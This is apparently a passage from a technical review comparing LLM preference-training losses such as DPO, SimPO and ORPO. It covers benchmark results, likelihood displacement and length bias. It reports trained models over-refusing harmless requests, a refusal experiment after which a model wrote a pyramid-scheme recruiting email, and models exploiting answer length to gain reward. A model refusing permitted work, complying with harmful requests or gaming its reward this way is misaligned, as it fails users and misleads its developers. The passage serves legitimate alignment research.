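Losses like KTO are called pointwise, and losses that depend only on the difference between the two scores are called pairwise. Cal-DPO, a pointwise variant of DPO, adds two squared terms that pull the chosen answer's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the rejected answer's towards −1/(2β). With β at 0.1, those terms add up to 13 when the chosen and rejected log-ratios are +2 and −3, and to 37 when they are −1 and −6, although the DPO loss is the same in both cases.

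| Loss | Shape | Reference model | Averages over tokens | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic | yes | no | pairwise |
| IPO | squared | yes | no | pairwise |
| SimPO | logistic, with margin | no | yes | pairwise |
| ORPO | logistic, plus SFT term | no | yes | pairwise |
| KTO | sigmoid | yes | no | pointwise |

### Twenty losses on one mathematics test

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each. The preference pairs consisted of the model's own solutions to school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The score is the percentage of 1,319 held-out problems that the trained model answers correctly.

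If no loss really differed from DPO and the nineteen comparisons were independent, there would still be a 62% probability that at least one came out significant at the usual 5% level. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons and so requires a p-value below 0.0026.

DPO averaged 49.8%, and no loss beat it by that standard. ORPO scored highest at 53.9% (p = 0.013), followed by DPOP, which penalises falls in the chosen answer's probability, at 53.6% (p = 0.019). SimPO scored lowest at 38.2%, and its deficit of 11.5 points was the only significant difference from DPO. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size, and recommends plain DPO.

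The 1-point estimate doesn't fit Li's own results. Only three of the 19 alternatives scored within a point of DPO, and the median difference was 2.4 points. The estimate is close to the 1.2-point spread among DPO, IPO and KTO in a separate comparison, where a bug gave every run the same data order regardless of seed. When Li fixed the bug and repeated that comparison with three seeds per method, the spread grew to 3.2 points, and the worst IPO run (52.0%) beat the best DPO run (49.6%).

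A failure to reach significance also means little with five runs per loss. DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. For an equally noisy loss, the true difference would have to be almost 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold, whereas Li states that five runs are enough to detect a one-point difference with that probability. A true gain of 4 points would pass about one time in six. Before correction, the 95% interval for ORPO's gain runs from about 1 to 7 points. It is also somewhat unclear what the five seeds measured, because 12 of the 20 losses each ended training with the same loss value on every seed, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in their accuracy.

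None of the 19 alternatives had a gain large enough to stand out in this design, but that doesn't show they are useless. ORPO's lead may well shrink in a repeat, since the best of 19 noisy results probably benefited from luck. Repeating the experiment would take little compute, because a run took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

Li also compared five methods at 7 billion parameters, and the order reversed. SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%), KTO (80.2%) and SFT (76.4%). These runs trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, though a check at 3 billion parameters suggests this made little difference. Each figure effectively comes from a single run, because the bug made the repeats identical.

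The reversal depends on how the test finds the answer. The scores above count an answer only if it follows a prescribed format. Under a looser rule for finding the final number, DPO leads with 85.0% and SimPO falls to fourth of the five with 81.0%. Format matters even more at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scores 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the loose one. The strict score therefore partly measures whether the model has learned the prescribed format. The gaps also nearly disappear on MATH, a test of harder, competition-level problems, where the 1.5-billion-parameter SimPO model scores 26.7% and the DPO model 26.5%.

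### What tuning changes

Li ran every loss at one learning rate and described the other settings as published defaults. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) used about 651 GPU-days, much of it for tuning, compared with about 10 for Li's whole study. They compared four pairwise and four pointwise losses, trying at least six values of β for each and usually three or four learning rates. They also removed the SFT term from ORPO and from a pointwise loss called ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), and added the β that both originally lacked. All eight losses could then start from the same SFT model.

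Tuning β alone raised ASFT's win rate on summaries of forum posts by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. Anyone who had compared the untuned versions would have drawn a very different conclusion from the one these results support:

| Loss | Ranking | Summaries, 3B model | Chat, 3B model | Chat, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% |
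| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% |

The summary scores are win rates against reference summaries, and the chat scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of loss hardly mattered on summaries or with the smaller chat model, except that ASFT did somewhat worse on summaries. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise losses averaged 27.7% and the pointwise losses 22.6%. The pairwise scores spanned only 1.4 points, and each score had a standard error of about 0.8.

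There are 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, and no other split gives as large a gap, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The same division appeared with Mistral 7B, another open model. On six mathematics tests, the pairwise losses led by 1.5 points with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and by less than a point with a 7-billion-parameter one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues chose each loss's best settings on the same benchmark they used to report results, which favours losses with more settings to choose from. Averaging each loss's three best runs reduces this bias, and at 8 billion parameters every pairwise loss still scores higher than every pointwise one. The lowest pairwise average is 25.7%, and the highest pointwise average is 22.8%.

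Their sweeps also suggest that Li's SimPO results came from the settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. To meet that margin, the chosen answer's tokens must on average be about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that SimPO worked best with β between 0.5 and 20. They also cite a recommendation from SimPO's inventors to set γ to half of β, while Li's γ was five times β. SimPO ranked first at 7 billion parameters in Li's study, but when Gorbatovski and colleagues tested a tuned Qwen model of that size on GSM8K, it scored 78.9%, the lowest of the eight, and DPO scored 83.0%. The two studies used different training pairs and started from different versions of the model, so this isn't an exact replication.

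### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste effort on the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Suppose β is 1 and both answers to a prompt have high scores, 3 for the chosen one and 1 for the rejected one, so the order is already right. A logistic pairwise loss pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength, σ(−2) or 0.12. ASFT pushes the chosen answer up by only 0.05 and the rejected one down by 0.73, because it penalises any rejected answer whose score is above zero. Most of that push lowers the level of the scores for this prompt and does little for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. If the model has limited capacity, this correction uses up some of it.

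One experiment compared the losses on tiny neural networks with one to eight hidden units, training each configuration 1,000 times. When a fixed bonus was added to both answers for half of the prompts, networks trained with pointwise losses partly removed the bonus and ranked fewer pairs correctly than those trained with pairwise losses. The gap was clear with three hidden units, small with one, and gone with more than four. Without the bonus, all the losses did equally well.

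In their account, the 3-billion-parameter chat model corresponds to the smallest network because its task is too hard for it under any loss. The summarising model has capacity to spare because its task is easy, and the 8-billion-parameter chat model falls in between. But they chose these difficulty levels to fit the results and didn't measure difficulty or spare capacity separately. When they measured how much scores varied from prompt to prompt in the trained language models, the 8-billion-parameter model showed the predicted difference and the smaller one gave mixed results.

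The pairwise loss's advantage is better supported than the explanation for it. The cleanest test used two further ways of scoring an answer, each with both a pairwise and a pointwise loss, so that only the type of ranking changed. The pairwise version did better in all four comparisons, by 0.2 and 0.3 points with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 2.4 and 0.9 points with the 14-billion-parameter one.

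### Adding one component at a time

Zhao and colleagues added components to DPO separately. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The model generated five answers per prompt, and a reward model chose the best and the worst to form a pair. DPO alone reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.9%. Averaging over tokens raised it by 2.4 points, a squared loss lowered it by 2.4, and a margin made almost no difference.

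The components also interact. Blending the SFT reference model with SimPO's imaginary reference model lowered DPO's score by 1.7 points, but raised it by 3.2 points when the loss averaged over tokens. Combining these two changes with a new learning-rate schedule and a weight for each pair, based on how uncertain the reference model is about the answers, brought the score to 51.7%. Zhao and colleagues chose the components step by step using AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so part of the gain may be specific to that test.

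Adding an SFT term lowered the score by 4.4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a similar drop in chat. When both versions started from an SFT model, ORPO scored 24.1% without its SFT term and 13.4% with it. In Li's mathematics experiment, however, ORPO came first with the term included. When that experiment was repeated with working seeds, plain SFT on correct solutions beat every loss that used the stored pairs. A likely reason is that a chosen solution to a school problem is usually correct and worth copying, while a chosen chat answer is only the better of two.

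Tuning also mattered here. After one pass through the data, SimPO led DPO by 10.0 points. After three passes and further tuning of both methods, it led by 4.8 points, but by only 0.8 when Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 as the judge.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study by number of runs, with more than 3,500 runs of 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It ran each algorithm over a grid of three settings with three values each. Its version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. DPO was among the best methods on both tasks, summarization and helpful/harmless dialogue, with a 69% win rate over the SFT model on each. IPO matched DPO on summarization but fell to 51% on dialogue, while KTO reached 57% on summarization and 59% on dialogue. The win rates come from 200 prompts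 and a judge that was right only about 70% of the time, so gaps of a few points mean little.

The next table gives each loss's lead over DPO, in points, in the three studies that held the data fixed.

| Loss | Li, 1.5B, mathematics | Li, 7B, mathematics | Zhao and colleagues, 8B, chat, one pass | Gorbatovski and colleagues, 8B, chat, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | +2.6 | −2.5 | −3.2 | +1.4 |
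| KTO | +0.7 | −3.6 | −2.3 | not tested |
| ORPO | +4.1 | not tested | −15.0 | +1.4 |
| SimPO | −11.5 | +2.0 | +10.0 | +0.8 |

Every alternative loss either beats DPO in at least one column and trails it in another, or matches it within the noise. The differences are smallest in the column with the most thorough tuning. No loss in these studies reliably beats DPO across models and tasks. KTO trailed DPO on both larger models in the table, which fits the finding that pointwise losses do worse.

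### What an average can hide

Average scores reveal large general differences. They show that preference training itself matters, since each of the eight tuned losses at least doubled the 8-billion-parameter SFT model's chat score of 10.3%. Based on these averages, a developer who has already tuned one pairwise loss has little reason to expect a better overall score from another.

Overall win rates are much less informative about a particular fault. Suppose a model behaves badly on 5% of prompts (about 40 of the 805 in AlpacaEval) and wins only 20% of its comparisons on those prompts. A new loss that raised this to 50% and changed nothing else would add 1.5 points to the overall win rate. With a standard error of 0.8 on each score, that gain is too small to distinguish from chance. A loss could also repair one fault and cause another, leaving the average unchanged.

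In Zhao and colleagues' tuned models, SimPO and DPO won nearly the same share of comparisons without the length correction (44.6% and 43.9%), but SimPO's answers were 19% shorter. A developer whose users complain about long-winded answers would care most about that difference in length, so experiments need to measure it directly.

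## Experiments on preferred answers that become less likely

An overall win rate can miss faults such as likelihood displacement, in which chosen answers lose probability while the loss goes down. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen answer's log-ratio is −2, and the rejected answer's is −12. The margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1 and the loss is about 0.313, less than half its starting value of 0.693. But the chosen answer is now about seven times less likely than under the reference model. Log-ratios of +5 and −5 would give the same loss.

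The lost probability has to go to other answers. If the chosen and rejected answers each start at 40%, the chosen one ends at 5.4%, the rejected one ends at practically zero, and all other answers together rise from 20% to 94.6%. The preference data has no labels for those other answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

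### Why similar answers fall together

Let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y), the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise y's log-probability fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g(chosen) − g(rejected). To a first approximation, the two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

chosen: |g(chosen)|² − g(chosen)·g(rejected)

rejected: g(chosen)·g(rejected) − |g(rejected)|²

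The product g(chosen)·g(rejected) is large when the two gradients point the same way, as they tend to for similar answers. If it exceeds |g(chosen)|², the chosen answer becomes less likely. The margin still grows, because its change is proportional to |g(chosen) − g(rejected)|², which is positive unless the two gradients are equal.

In a model with two parameters, suppose g(chosen) is (1, 0) and g(rejected) is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected answer's by 2 − 5 = −3, both multiplied by the step size. The update that makes the rejected answer less likely therefore also makes the chosen one less likely. This can happen with a single pair, whereas the misfit that AuxDPO repairs arises when different pairs require conflicting changes to a model with limited capacity.

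DPO can make the chosen answer less likely when the rejected answer's gradient points in the same direction but is larger. Similarity alone does not cause this, because two identical answers have identical gradients, which cancel, so DPO makes no update from them. Public datasets contain many pairs of similar answers. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which both answers are "Female." In another, both answers report that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds only that he is the protagonist.

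The gradients also help explain which answers become more likely. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and has another list, called an unembedding, for each token. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the token's score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose one entry in the unembeddings measures how negative a word is, and No and Never differ only in that entry. Training the model to prefer No to Never then lowers the corresponding entry in the hidden embedding. Lowering it by 1 has the following effect.

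| Token | Negativity | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | +1 | 10% | 47% |
| No | 1 | −1 | 80% | 51% |
| Never | 2 | −2 | 10% | 2% |

The loss falls because the odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 8:1 to about 22:1, but most of the probability that "No" loses goes to "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, the tokens that gain the most probability are those whose unembeddings best match the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

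They also prove that the chosen token could not lose probability if the hidden embedding stayed fixed and only the unembeddings changed. Ren and Sutherland suggested that pushing down a rejected answer shifts its probability onto tokens that were already likely. The proof counts against this explanation because their analysis kept the hidden embedding fixed.

### Training on a single word

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on many pairs or many tokens, or on the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these was necessary. They asked three models whether they would say a given statement, then ran 100 steps of DPO on that one prompt with a pair of one-word answers. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of words and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

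| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Contrary words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | none |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 99% to 77% | none |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | none |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

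The probability of preferred answers also fell without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO, so none of the causes proposed earlier is necessary for the fall. Training on more pairs can still make it worse, because one pair can lower the probability of another pair's preferred answer even if the two don't contradict each other.

These figures are less alarming than they look because they measure the largest fall between any two training steps, and so include probabilities that rose before falling and later recovered. In the Llama runs that trained the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" ended on average 86 points above where it started. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 40 points after five steps, but by step 25 the gains had shifted to "no" with a leading space, which is harmless. The reversals of meaning were mostly temporary,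 but they may still matter in practice because ordinary training passes over each pair only a few times and could stop during one.

### Refusal training that lowered the refusal rate

The stronger evidence comes from a safety experiment that measured how models behaved after training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They used about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

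After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In one example, Llama had written two nearly identical refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training on all the pairs, including that one, it wrote the email.

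For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. This is the No-over-Never problem with longer answers. The model generated the pairs itself, so using on-policy data did not prevent the problem. It probably made it worse, since a model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals. However, the team used the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, and a lower one might have done less damage.

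### Finding the harmful pairs

To find such pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H(y) be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model produces as it reads answer y token by token. The score is

H(chosen)·H(rejected) − |H(chosen)|²

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with H in place of g. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. Computing it requires one pass through the dataset and no training. The exact theory multiplies each product of embeddings by a coefficient that can be positive or negative. The score replaces every coefficient with 1, which is a rough simplification because only about 69% of the coefficients were positive.

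The simplified score worked well in tests. The team sorted preference pairs from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the likelihood of the chosen answers fell. Training on the highest-scoring groups made the chosen answers much less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring groups made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the falls.

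High-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected answer, so filtering by the raw score would favour long chosen answers. For the safety experiment, the team therefore divided the score by answer length. They kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores and compared training on these with three alternatives: DPO on all pairs, DPO with an SFT term added to the loss, and DPO on new pairs. Each new pair contained a refusal and a compliant answer, both written by various other models and labelled by people.

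| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger gain than with the SFT term |
| DPO, new pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the team had tuned the weight of that term to maximise refusals. The chosen answers still lost a lot of probability after filtering. Refusals probably increased anyway because most of the remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. Training on these pairs makes compliant answers less likely, so the probability one refusal loses can shift to refusals with different wording. A drop in the chosen answers' probability is therefore not a reliable sign of failure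 on its own, and a developer should sample answers from the trained model to check its behaviour.

Filtering by this score counts as a change to the loss because it uses only the stored answers and the model being trained. But it is a drastic change, since keeping 5% of the 370 pairs leaves about 18. The benefit remained when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15%, or about 55 pairs, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more. They did not test whether such filtering helps in general chat, where discarding most of the data could do much more harm.

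### Losses that hold the chosen answer up

Several losses keep all the pairs but give more weight to raising the chosen answer than to lowering the rejected one. For a single pair, each moves the parameters along

a · g(chosen) − b · g(rejected)

with a larger than b, where DPO has a equal to b. In the two-parameter example, with b set to 1, the ratio of the weights has the following effect on the log-probabilities.

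| a/b | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 2.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

A ratio of 2 stops the preferred answer from becoming less likely but halves the speed at which the gap between the two answers grows. At a ratio of 3, the model no longer learns to tell the two answers apart. The best ratio depends on how much the gradients overlap, which varies from pair to pair, so no single setting suits a whole dataset.

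**An added likelihood term** subtracts λ · log π(chosen) from the loss. This is the SFT term in the refusal experiment. DPO's push has strength β · σ(−margin), which starts at 0.05 when β is 0.1. With λ at 0.05, the push on the chosen answer is initially 2 times the push on the rejected one. As the margin grows, DPO's push weakens while the added term's stays constant, so the ratio reaches about 2.9 at a margin of 1. Training therefore increasingly resembles imitation of the chosen answers.

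Pal and colleagues proposed **DPOP** (DPO-Positive) in the 2024 paper *Smaug*. While the chosen answer is less likely than at the start of training, DPOP multiplies its log-ratio by 1 + λ. With λ at 5, the pair with log-ratios of −2 and −12 has a margin of 0.1 × (−12 + 12) = 0, and the loss returns to 0.693. Raising the chosen answer's log-probability then increases the margin six times as much as lowering the rejected answer's by the same amount. Once the chosen answer is back at its starting probability, DPOP is the same as DPO and adds no further incentive to raise it.

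DPO-Shift weakens the push against the rejected answer by multiplying that answer's log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1, so the chosen answer's log-ratio has 1/f times as much weight. Yang and colleagues prove that, after a single training step, the chosen answer's log-probability and a smoothed measure of how often the model ranks pairs correctly each differ from their values under DPO by an amount proportional to 1 − f. Whether each difference is positive or negative depends on the gradients. Using an SFT version of Llama 3 8B and the UltraFeedback test set, they found that a lower f would raise the chosen answer's log-probability in 71.4% of pairs and reduce the ranking measure in 81.7%.

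Because of this trade-off, they recommend keeping f close to 1, either fixed or changing steadily during training. They report that this greatly reduces displacement and gives better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. However, an f close to 1 achieves little for strongly overlapping pairs. In the two-parameter example, an f of 0.9 would only shrink the chosen answer's fall from 1 to 0.8.

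### Safety training that refuses too much

A newer loss limits how far either answer can move. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, combine two terms:

−log σ(log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) + τ) + β · [log cosh(s(chosen)/2) + log cosh(s(rejected)/2)]

Here s is an answer's log-ratio. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, makes each term in the brackets grow as s moves away from zero in either direction. The bracketed terms add up to 5.7 for log-ratios of −2 and −12, and to 3.6 for +5 and −5, so Suan distinguishes two cases that are equivalent under DPO.

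The first term's gradient also shrinks much sooner than DPO's. Suppose the reference model gives both answers the same probability. With τ at 1, the setting Cherednichenko and Klypa chose, the first term's gradient has shrunk by 99% by the time the preferred answer's log-probability is 5 higher than the other's. DPO's gradient, with β at 0.1, has shrunk by only about a quarter at that point.

Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on about 27,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded, how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous (over-refusal), and how helpful the answers to ordinary requests were, as rated by a judge model. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models and over the tests of each kind.

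| Method | Harmful requests that succeed | Over-refusal | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.8% | 3.0% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 28.5% | 3.69 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 5.6% | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 19.2% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 5.7% | 4.16 |

Harmful requests succeeded about twice as often against models trained with Suan as against models trained with DPO, and DPO had the lower rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and test. Suan's advantage is that it removes most harmful answers while adding few needless refusals. SafeDPO's low success rate for harmful requests is partly misleading, because some of its models wrote such poor answers that their safety scores mean little.

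The setup of the comparison somewhat favours Suan. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings on three of the tests in these averages, using one of the eight models, but ran the other methods with their published defaults. When they varied β for DPO and SafeDPO on that model, Suan still did better on over-refusal and helpfulness.

The evidence that preventing displacement reduced over-refusal is weaker. Cherednichenko and Klypa show for only one model, Gemma 2, that the chosen answers lost much of their probability under DPO but stayed close to their reference-model probability under Suan. Of the eight models, Gemma 2 had the lowest over-refusal rate under DPO.

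Suan's loss takes ordinary preference pairs, so it needs no extra labels during training. SafeDPO needs a flag on every answer to show whether it is safe. It uses the flags to reverse pairs in which only the chosen answer is unsafe and to drop pairs in which both are. But Cherednichenko and Klypa used safety flags already in the dataset to decide which answer in each pair to mark as chosen. Somebody still had to judge the safety of every answer, and with Suan developers can discard the flags only after the pairs have been made.

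The chosen answers became less likely in both experiments, but DPO reduced refusals in the one by Razin and colleagues and made them excessive in this one. The preference pairs probably explain the difference. Most pairs in the earlier experiment compared one refusal with another, while the pairs here compared safe answers with unsafe ones. Training on safe and unsafe answers teaches a model to avoid anything resembling the unsafe ones, and it doesn't discourage the model from refusing harmless requests.

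### When to change the loss and when to change the pairs

Displacement is often harmless in open-ended chat, because a request for a workout plan or a recipe has many good answers and the model can move from one to another. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following despite displacement. Mathematics is different because few answers are correct, so when a correct solution loses probability, almost all of it goes to wrong ones. Several earlier teams had found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

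A loss that keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling makes most sense when that answer is worth copying. This fits the loss comparisons, in which SFT terms looked more useful for school mathematics than for chat. DPOP is the more cautious choice for chat because its added penalty applies only when the chosen answer's probability drops below its starting value.

Changing the weight of a comparison cannot make it informative about something on which its two answers agree. If both answers are refusals, the rater's label is the same whether refusing was right or wrong. An SFT term can still preserve refusals because it trains the model to imitate the chosen answer regardless of the rejected one, and this prevented the damage in the refusal experiment. To learn when to refuse and when to help, a model needs pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies, for both harmless and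 harmful prompts. Filtering can only select such pairs from the existing data, which contained a few dozen in that experiment. Llama complied with about a quarter of the unsafe prompts before training, so sampling more than two answers per prompt would have produced more such pairs, but it would also have required more generation and judging.

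## Experiments on length, random label errors and over-optimisation

DPO adds up one log-ratio for every token, so an answer can gain implicit reward just by being longer. If training makes every token in both answers slightly more likely, with a log-ratio of 0.02 each, the total is 2 for a 100-token answer and 6 for a 300-token one. With β at 0.1, the longer answer's implicit reward is higher by 0.1 × (6 − 2) = 0.4, a difference due entirely to length rather than quality.

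Whether this lowers the loss depends on the labels. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513 if the chosen answer is the longer one, and rises to 0.913 if it is the shorter one. When both cases are equally common, the average loss rises slightly, so training does not favour the shortcut. When raters choose longer answers clearly more often, the average loss falls, so training can amplify their existing preference for length.

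### How much length the training adds

DPO can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a large increase in length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen answers were on average 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and 8% longer in a dataset of forum summaries. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β made them even longer.

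Park and colleagues also checked how well an answer's length predicts its implicit reward. Length explained little or none of the variance on the stored answers but 30% to 46% on answers that the trained model wrote itself, which they take as a sign that the model exploits length outside its training data. The doubled answers are better evidence of this, because part of the correlation is arithmetic. When the policy writes the answers, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the total tends to grow with length whatever the model has learned.

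Comparing results across datasets helps to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the raters. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists the length of AlpacaEval answers before and after training with several losses. The paper's own loss, LMPO, averages over tokens as SimPO does and adds a margin that depends on the lengths and probabilities of the two answers.

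| Starting model | Change with DPO | Change with SimPO | Change with LMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | +37% | +67% | +25% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +8% | +40% | +12% |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | +73% | +99% | +75% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | −2% | −7% | −7% |

The two Llama rows used different preference pairs. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that chosen answers were 14% longer than rejected ones in the pairs for the SFT model, and 2% shorter in the pairs for the Instruct model. DPO made the SFT model's answers much longer but did not lengthen the Instruct model's, as these differences would predict. However, the Instruct model already wrote much longer answers before DPO, which left less room for growth, so the labels may not fully explain the result.

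### Penalties and averages

Park and colleagues charge the model for length. They subtract α · |y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens and α is the price of each one. Repeating the DPO derivation with this reward gives

−log σ(β · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)] + α · (|chosen| − |rejected|))

where s is an answer's log-ratio, as before. Both log-ratios start at zero. With α at 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 200 tokens longer starts with a margin of 2, so its push on the model has strength σ(−2), or 0.12, instead of the usual 0.5 (both multiplied by β). If the chosen answer is 200 tokens shorter, the strength is 0.88. The model therefore learns mostly from the pairs in which the longer answer lost.

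The penalty brought answer lengths close to those of the SFT model. At the same β, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither difference was significant. The penalty did improve win rates among models with equally long answers. Plain DPO kept its answers short only with a high β, which also limited everything else it could learn. Penalised models with a low β matched that length and had win rates close to 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries.

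Later results are less consistent. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the penalty raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 49.0% to 52.1% on Llama 3 8B Instruct but lowered it from 22.9% to 20.9% on the SFT version. The SFT version's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, also fell from 38.5% to 28.7%. The penalty works only on features the developer has identified and can count, so it suits length better than tone.

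Averaging over tokens, as SimPO does, removes the advantage of extra tokens without an explicit length penalty. In the opening example, both answers would score 0.02. *SimPO* (2024) reports that removing this averaging did more damage than removing any other component tested. Without averaging, the model learned pairs with a shorter chosen answer so poorly that it ranked the rejected answer higher.

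SimPO probably needs to average log-probabilities over tokens more than DPO does because it has no reference model. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 300-token answer totals −300 and a 100-token answer totals −100. Without averaging, a pair gets the full gradient weight when the chosen answer is the longer one, since it starts 200 behind, and almost none when the chosen answer is the shorter one, since it starts 200 ahead. DPO's log-ratios all start at zero, regardless of length.

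Averaging does not guarantee short answers. SimPO's answers were 15% to 30% longer than DPO's in three of the four rows above. The exception is the model on which Zhao and colleagues found SimPO's answers to be shorter. Averaging removes a reward for length but adds nothing that favours short answers, and predictable filler can raise an answer's average log-probability. LMPO's extra term kept answers shorter than SimPO's in the first three rows, with a similar or better length-controlled win rate. But with the Llama SFT model on Arena-Hard, LMPO produced the longest answers of any loss tested.

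Huang and colleagues found a case in which averaging hurt. Their method weights each token by how much attention the model pays to it when judging the two answers, and scales the weights so that they add up to the answer's length. Dropping that scaling turns the sum into a weighted average. On Llama 3 8B Instruct it had these effects:

| Test | Weighted sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 60.8% | 62.0% |
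| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.1% | 44.6% |

They suspect that the average is the wrong target, because RLHF maximises an answer's total reward, not its reward per token. The judge may also be part of the explanation, since the only score that improved is the one corrected for length, and the others could have fallen partly because the judge saw shorter answers. A mismatched β is an unlikely cause, because they raised it from 0.005 to 2, close to the 1.8 that would have kept the average strength of the loss unchanged for answers of about 360 tokens. They tested only one model, but a drop of 7.5 points on Arena-Hard is large enough that a developer should test averaging before adopting it.

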